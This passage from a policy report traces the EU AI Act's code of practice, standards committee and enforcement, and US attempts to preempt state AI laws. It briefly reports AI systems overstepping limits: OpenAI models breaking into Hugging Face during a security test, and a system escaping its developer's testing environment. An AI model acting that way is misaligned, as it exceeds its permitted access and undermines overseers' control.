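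### France, Germany and Italy oppose binding duties

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for those that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. Because a model like GPT-4 has no single use, the Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the developers of foundation models, the usual name then for models that many different products can share. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, says the biggest developers wanted the rules to cover only the companies that put such models to use.

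No EU rule covered foundation models in 2023, so developers were defending the status quo. Like the opponents of SB 1047 a year later, they had reason to expect defeat. The European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha went to their own governments, whereas SB 1047's opponents would appeal to the public. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated an unofficial paper asking for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Under their proposal, developers would publish data sheets describing their models and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

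The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, and with any fourth country they could have blocked the Act in the Council. The developers therefore had little need for wider support. Their choice is better evidence that each side looks for the friendliest venue than that the losing side tries to involve more people. Supporters of binding rules appealed more widely. On November 28 a group of AI experts published a letter warning the German government that history would judge the Act a failure if it left out foundation models.

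Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated for 36 hours in December. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the two levels of rules in the compromise. Every developer of a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a foundation model, must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

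France, Germany and Italy lost on their main demand, since the duties are binding and carry fines. But the compromise kept a version of the instrument they preferred, a code of practice. Legislators wrote the duties in a few short articles, and a developer could not tell from the words "assess and mitigate" which risks to look for, which tests to use, or whether outsiders had to take part. The code would answer those questions.

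### A code and a standards committee

The code covers only general-purpose models. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or grades students, the details come from harmonised standards, technical documents that private standards organizations write at the Commission's request. Two of these organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

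| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
| Who may attend | Developers and national authorities by invitation; others in a supporting role | Experts nominated by national standards bodies; four EU-funded interest groups, without votes |
| Who holds the pen | 13 independent experts | Working groups of JTC 21 |
| Who decides | The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate | National bodies vote, then the Commission accepts or rejects the text |
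| Legal effect | Voluntary; signatories may use it to show that they comply | Voluntary; a company that follows an accepted standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity" |

Under a presumption of conformity, authorities treat a company that follows a harmonised standard as meeting the requirements the standard covers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law, although private organizations write them. Codes have a weaker legal effect, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that later amended the Act, described as "limited". But the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that regulators might look harder at developers who refused to sign, since they would have to show compliance some other way.

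### How discrimination left the list of systemic risks

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received 430 submissions on the code, and almost 1,000 organizations and individuals asked to take part. The experts in charge of the text included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most participants could comment on drafts, but developers also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory says other groups were absent from these workshops. A participant from a nonprofit described the process to the Observatory as "voluntary, company-driven".

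Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another of the chairs, justified involving the companies so closely by arguing that the developers, most of them from outside Europe, would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they were "uniquely placed to address". The people drafting tests for a model do need to hear from those who build it. But the public could not find out what the companies asked for in those workshops, so the best evidence of their influence is how the text changed.

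The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination was still on the list in December. In March the chairs cut the required list to cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and moved discrimination to a longer list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several legislators who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that protection of fundamental rights had become voluntary.

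The Act's definition of systemic risk gives each side an argument. It covers only dangers specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can discriminate too. But it also names fundamental rights among the things that a systemic risk can damage. The chairs kept the same four risks in the final text of July 10, 2025, and added a procedure in which each company must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company therefore has to consider discrimination but can conclude that its model poses no such risk. British ministers had made a similar choice a month before the March draft, when they renamed their AI Safety Institute.

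A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described the duties more broadly, listing threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks that the code names. This press release is closer to what the protesting legislators wanted, but it does not change the code.

The companies got less of what they might have wanted on outside evaluation. The final code requires developers of the riskiest models to have independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often because the field has few evaluators. Even so, the code goes further than SB 53, which does not require outside evaluation.

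The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders ultimately contributed to the code. About two dozen companies had signed it by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral also signed, although it had lobbied against binding duties less than two years earlier. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, avoiding the commitments on copyright and transparency. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

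Nearly all the large Western developers accepted the code, perhaps because they had softened it or because they preferred known rules to an argument with the regulator. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the companies had not written the code for themselves.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who leads one of the committee's working groups, appeals for help and tells readers to ask their national body to nominate them. Anyone who pays a national body's membership fee can seek a place in its delegation, and a company with offices in several countries can do this through several national bodies.

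The committee does not publish a membership list, and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attended or whom they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory instead searched LinkedIn and other public pages, and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%, while 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Four worked for Microsoft and four for IBM. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the group missed over a quarter of them.

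The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it accepted that industry supplied most of the experts, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that, according to the committee's own questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

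The two counts may not conflict. If the 24 consultants in the watchdog's sample described themselves as independent, the share from companies would fall to 38%, and everyone else would make up 62%. The watchdog objects to counting consultants that way because they do not have to disclose their clients. Nobody outside the committee can settle the matter, since even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

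The number of participants may matter less than time and money. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and "maximum five" write the standards. Another expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. At least three national delegations often had a Microsoft employee as their head, although a head must present the position the delegation's members agreed on.

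The EU pays four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. One of them, the European Trade Union Confederation, gets about €366,000 a year for standards work of every kind, including AI. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He had also published a chart of the committee's work in progress, a step he called highly unusual for a standards body.

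The outsiders do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that anyone in a member country may also comment on a draft during public enquiry, even without joining a national body. By then, though, the working group has agreed on a text, and commenters have to persuade the group to change it.

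### A dispute that the companies lost

One dispute shows the extent and limits of companies' influence in such a venue. The worldwide standards bodies ISO and IEC had already published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the European standard for quality management. Adopting it would have let companies follow one set of rules worldwide.

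In the international standard, "risk" means risk to the organization, including its profits, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company following the international definition could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own commercial opportunities. The argument over the definition delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The experts then went through the international text line by line and kept only what fitted the Act. The Commission also ruled the international standard unsuitable.

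Here the companies had experience, numbers and an existing draft, but they still did not get what they asked for, probably because the Commission could reject the finished standard. The NIH had similar power over biologists through its grants. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found several gaps. Seven officials attend the committee's meetings, but they cannot vote and do not draft the text.

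Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent years on such committees, thinks the more important defeat came before anyone drafted a standard, when industry persuaded legislators that discrimination was a technical problem. A standard can list steps for finding bias in data, but a company can complete them all and still sell a system that discriminates. A standard cannot easily set an acceptable level of bias, because that is a question of values, like the one Cohen thought US nuclear regulators had been unable to settle. Culpepper found that managers usually get the rules they want on issues that few voters follow, and few voters follow standards committees.

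Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, have proposed moving such questions back to a public body. They want the Commission itself to write "common specifications" for digital products that arouse strong political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Act allows this, but the Commission said in its February 2026 reply that it had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if the committee's standards proved inadequate.

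Corporate Europe Observatory also complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions but cannot overrule them. The Commission replied that it had to keep the committee's preparatory papers confidential to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On November 25 she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The complaint brought the dispute to a wider audience, but the membership list stayed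 secret.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

JTC 21's slow progress became a reason to change the law. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but by February 2026 the Commission had not accepted any standards under the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. These companies were now the challengers, and they took their case to the public, as Schattschneider's theory would predict.

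The Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have started the high-risk rules once standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. This closed a loophole that would have let members of JTC 21 who disliked the rules postpone them, at least until the final deadline, by working slowly.

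The amendments became law in July 2026 and changed the timetable as follows:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
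| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |

The European Parliament and Council cited both the late standards and national governments' slowness in appointing regulators as reasons for the delay. Some people involved in JTC 21 suspected that large companies had wanted the standards to run late. Nobody has shown this, and the quarrel over ISO/IEC 42001 would have slowed the committee even if everyone had acted in good faith. The delay gave companies that make high-risk systems 12 to 16 more months to comply.

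The same law bans AI systems that produce images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, and no standards committee had to define the harm first. Cobb and Elder would expect an issue that needs no technical knowledge to move faster than a dispute about quality management.

### Enforcement begins

The Commission could not punish developers of general-purpose models during the first year that their duties applied. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026),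 while the companies it supervises employ thousands.

The AI Office's powers took effect a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The code names loss of control as a systemic risk, but evidently this had not ensured that regulators heard about such an incident first.

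Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent those requests on August 24. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. News reports linked the requests to the summer's incidents. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a less dramatic account, in which the 30 or more companies were those that had not published a proper summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. A separate set of questions, on security, monitoring and independent outside evaluation, went to developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models. If that account is right, most of the first requests concerned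 copyright and transparency, not the danger of models escaping control.

The requests come before any formal investigation and do not imply that a company broke the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab 48 reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that a scientific panel of 60 experts was advising her officials. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet hold every developer to the full set of duties.

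## The attempt to replace state AI laws with one federal rule

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the European Union's AI law, which covers 27 countries, so the rules for American developers come from the states. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed rules for the largest developers, and other states regulate how businesses use AI. Since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override these laws, which is called federal preemption. Preemption can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state laws, or a floor, which allows them.

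Under preemption, Congress would decide what fifty state legislatures decide now, so companies would have to win only once. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it. The governor signed it anyway. By the association's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Although fewer than one in eight passed, a national company has to comply with all of those and may have to fight the others again the next year.

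Officials made eight attempts between May 2025 and November 2026, and the later ones generally reached fewer state laws:

| Date | Proposal | State laws it targeted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Nearly all limits on AI, for ten years | Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Clause for the defense bill | Enforcement of state AI laws | Congress left it out |
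| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | "Onerous" AI laws | In force |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework | Rules on AI development, and undue burdens on lawful use | Advice to Congress |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act | Rules on model development, for three years | Sponsors rewrote it |
| July 1, 2026 | Trade commission's policy statement | Laws that conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
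| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | In committee |
| November 19, 2026 | Representative Trahan's rewrite | Only laws weaker than the federal rule | Outline published |

### The budget and defense bills of 2025

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried most of President Donald Trump's tax and spending program. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that promoted AI. It would have covered rules on both hiring software and catastrophic risk.

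A must-pass bill narrows participation because a member can reject one clause only by voting against the whole bill. Few people may notice the clause. The House passed the budget bill by a single vote in May, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium.

Opponents of the moratorium brought state officials into the dispute. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it, and parents' groups argued that it would cancel state laws protecting children online. Supporters in the Senate cut it to five years. The moratorium had survived as part of a large budget bill, but the rules for such bills let any senator force a recorded vote on an amendment. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, used that rule to get a separate vote on the moratorium,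 and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had backed the moratorium joined the majority once they saw that it would lose.

By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to carry preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A few people decide what goes into it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, which relied on anonymous sources for the talks, House and Senate leaders had already approved three additions to the 2026 bill when Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman to consent, did so on December 3.

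Preemption also failed in the 2025 defense bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A closed process does not always favor industry. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied with White House support and kept a limit on its sales out of the 2025 bill, but the three additions of December 2026 restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

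### An executive order and a letter to Utah

After both bills failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The order required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose any of their funding from a $42.5 billion broadband program that was left after they paid for new networks.

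An executive order lets even fewer people take part than a must-pass bill does, since it needs the president's signature and no vote. But a president's instruction to federal officials doesn't override a conflicting state law, as an act of Congress does. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days that the president had no power to eliminate state laws. The task force could sue, but judges would decide whether a law stood, and the broadband condition could only make a law expensive for a state to keep.

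The opponents were again largely other officials. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to a separate effort by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that by June the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts.

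A letter was more effective in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, and put the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also have had to publish a plan for protecting children, which SB 53 does not require. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

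Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on February 12, 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". A Utah House committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. By writing to one legislative leader, the White House avoided a public campaign against a Republican child-safety measure, which would have been awkward for a Republican administration.

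On June 23 Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary. Many things affect a primary, so the result is poor evidence that Utah Republicans voted on AI policy, but defying the White House on it evidently did Fiefia little harm. Despite the letter, he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

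### The White House framework and Colorado's new law

On March 20 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. It also argued that states should not punish developers when other people use their models to break the law. The framework would still let states enforce general child-protection laws, including laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. This exception may reflect the 2025 fight, when child safety was one of the strongest arguments against the moratorium. EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while CCIA's president, Matt Schruers,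 welcomed its urgency.

Colorado passed a general AI Act in 2024. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and so did the Justice Department. Before any court ruled, the legislature passed a replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The new law relies mainly on notice requirements. EPIC complained, in comments quoted by Broadband Breakfast, that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

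It is hard to establish how much the lawsuits contributed. Polis had signed the 2024 act with public reservations, and businesses had pressed for changes ever since, so the legislature might have weakened it anyway. But the suits gave opponents a reason to demand a quick rewrite, and the federal government got a weaker law without having to win in court. No judge ruled on the administration's claims about state AI laws, and since its legal theory was doubtful, that was about the best result it could get.

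### What the Great American AI Act would have overridden

In the spring of 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of the largest developers. Days later, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the timing was probably not a coincidence. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that AI policy will last only if both parties write it.

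The key clause in the draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still apply their general laws, hear ordinary lawsuits for damages and regulate models already on the market. But "development" includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and most of SB 53 concerns that decision. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized", but the draft made no distinction between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

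In return for preemption, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an audit by a licensed outside auditor every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. SB 53 requires no audit, so the federal rule would have been stricter in some ways for the largest developers. The audit requirement would have lapsed after three years, like the preemption clause.

Three details favored the companies. The draft's safety duties applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its ban on state laws covered the development of any model. States would have lost power over the development of smaller models, even though the draft set no safety duties for them. The draft also protected licensed auditors from state lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.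 State attorneys general could have enforced the audit rules, but their cases would have had to stop whenever the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but that a court might treat it as a rule on development if it forced a company to train or test its chatbot differently before release.

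### The opposition to the draft

Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety groups objected too, though they might have welcomed a federal bill on catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the loss of state laws a "generational mistake". That week his group began running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

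On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas refused to consider preemption, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The opponents therefore included both people who wanted much stricter AI rules and people who distrusted federal power. They only had to agree that states should be free to set their own AI policy. That made their coalition easier to assemble than the one behind SB 1047, whose members had to support one particular set of duties.

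On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The letter mattered more for the number of states represented than for the number of signers, who were fewer than 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. The Republican signers included Fiefia. The signers did not trust the exceptions for general laws and for rules on use, and predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Companies would have had good reason to try, since the freeze would have blocked any state law that their lawyers could get a court to treat as a rule on development.

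Schattschneider's idea that the losing side brings in more people only partly fits this case. The defenders of state laws did so when they looked likely to lose. The companies and their allies were trailing in some states but moved the decision to places where few people would take part. That supports the rival idea that each side looks for the friendliest venue.

### One national rule or many state ones

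The industry's best argument is about cost. Schruers told a conference in Washington on December 1 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States may also define the same AI product differently. He argued that a large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may have to withdraw from some states. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so more than 90% of the estimate depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow businesses down.

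This argument is much weaker for the laws that the federal bills would override. Future of Privacy Forum found that the three state frontier laws share most of their definitions and duties. Where they differ, a developer can follow the strictest. For example, New York and Illinois require reports of most serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A company able to train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations can afford to meet the shorter deadline. Schruers's examples of conflict came from online safety laws, and both the June draft and the bill that followed it would leave most of those in place.

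The stronger argument for a single federal rule on catastrophic risk is that the harm can spread from one state to another. A disease that someone spreads from Nevada with a model's help will harm people in Utah whatever Utah's law requires. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that no state can match. Even Fiefia told the conference that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Under that division, most of his own HB 286 would have been a matter for Congress, but he wrote it because Congress had not acted.

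The main argument against preempting state laws is the states' record. The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill about three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Had it stayed in, states could not have enforced any of the three frontier laws, and the members of Congress who later wrote a federal version would have had no state laws to borrow from. They took SB 53's 15-day reporting period and its computing threshold almost unchanged, which fits Fiefia's description of the states as "laboratories of democracy". He also argued that what Congress knew when it voted would be out of date before a pause ended, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

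Uniformity is a reasonable goal if Congress writes a federal rule that works, but it was a poor argument for the 2025 moratorium, which included no such rule.

### From the FRONTIER Act to a federal floor

The administration kept trying to preempt state laws without Congress. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to invite public comment on a proposed policy statement. The president had not asked for the public's views in December. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that act nearly seven weeks before the vote. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

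Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. According to a release from Trahan, copied on the site Capitol Releases, seven weeks of comments had narrowed its preemption of state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not forbid all state rules on model development. State laws protecting minors and state rules for businesses that use AI would survive. Most of HB 286 would fall, but its child protection plan might not.

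The bill's federal duties rise with a company's size. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit, and those that have spent $10 billion would need a licensed outside body to assess them continuously, with a minimum revenue for each tier. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. California's SB 53 gives the state no comparable power.

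Supporters made both arguments for the bill. In the release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", while Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although he wanted some flaws fixed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed it later, according to another release on Obernolte's site. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office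 quoted in support.

The change between June and July is fairly good evidence that bringing more people into the dispute affected its outcome. The sponsors published their text, many different people attacked one clause, and the sponsors narrowed that clause while keeping the outside audits. However, the sponsors had asked for comments and needed votes from Democrats whose leaders were preparing their own AI agenda, so they might have narrowed it anyway. Opponents of SB 1047 also won changes in 2024, but those amendments weakened the bill's safety duties.

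The November election then gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The new version would also require more incident reports, and audits of systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan probably had more freedom to make them once Democrats no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, though Trump could still veto it.

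A federal floor gives the states much of what they argue for but leaves the industry with something close to what it has now. It also raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective, which a ceiling avoids. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the one in the June draft, but that draft's definition of an incident was broader than the states' in some respects and narrower in others. A state law could therefore be stricter on timing but looser on coverage, and a court would have to weigh the two. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard and let judges settle any direct conflicts under ordinary rules.

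Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. At the December 1 conference, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would go very far.

### Which committee would write the rule

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again. In July the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and then to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The choice of committee matters because the chair controls the agenda and decides which bills reach a vote (The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026)). Some Democrats want a single new committee for AI.

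Congress has given one committee charge of a new technology before, with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. An AI committee might come to protect its industry, as that one did, if companies concentrated their lobbying on its members and critics had no other committee to turn to. In its first years it might instead scrutinize the industry, because a new committee with a dramatic subject has good reason to hold public hearings. Much would depend on its powers, since most select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor, while the atomic energy committee could do both.

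Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying House leaders against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Zoe Lofgren, who had urged California's legislators to set SB 1047 aside, will probably lead the Science Committee. She told FedScoop that AI legislation was one of her priorities (FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, sits on Energy and Commerce, so a new committee with power over bills could also take the act away from her own panel.

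In the meantime, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus is an informal group with no authority to move a bill, but it plans to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee on AI and challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership. Democrats reelected Schumer on December 1, and he has not taken a position on a joint committee.

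## New York's RAISE Act and AI money in the 2026 elections

AI investors had been preparing since August 2025 for the election that chose the members of Congress who will take up these questions in January. Two rival donor networks formed, one that wanted light federal regulation and one that wanted stricter rules. Each spent more on the fight over Alex Bores's candidacy than on any other race. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

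### The RAISE Act from June to December 2025

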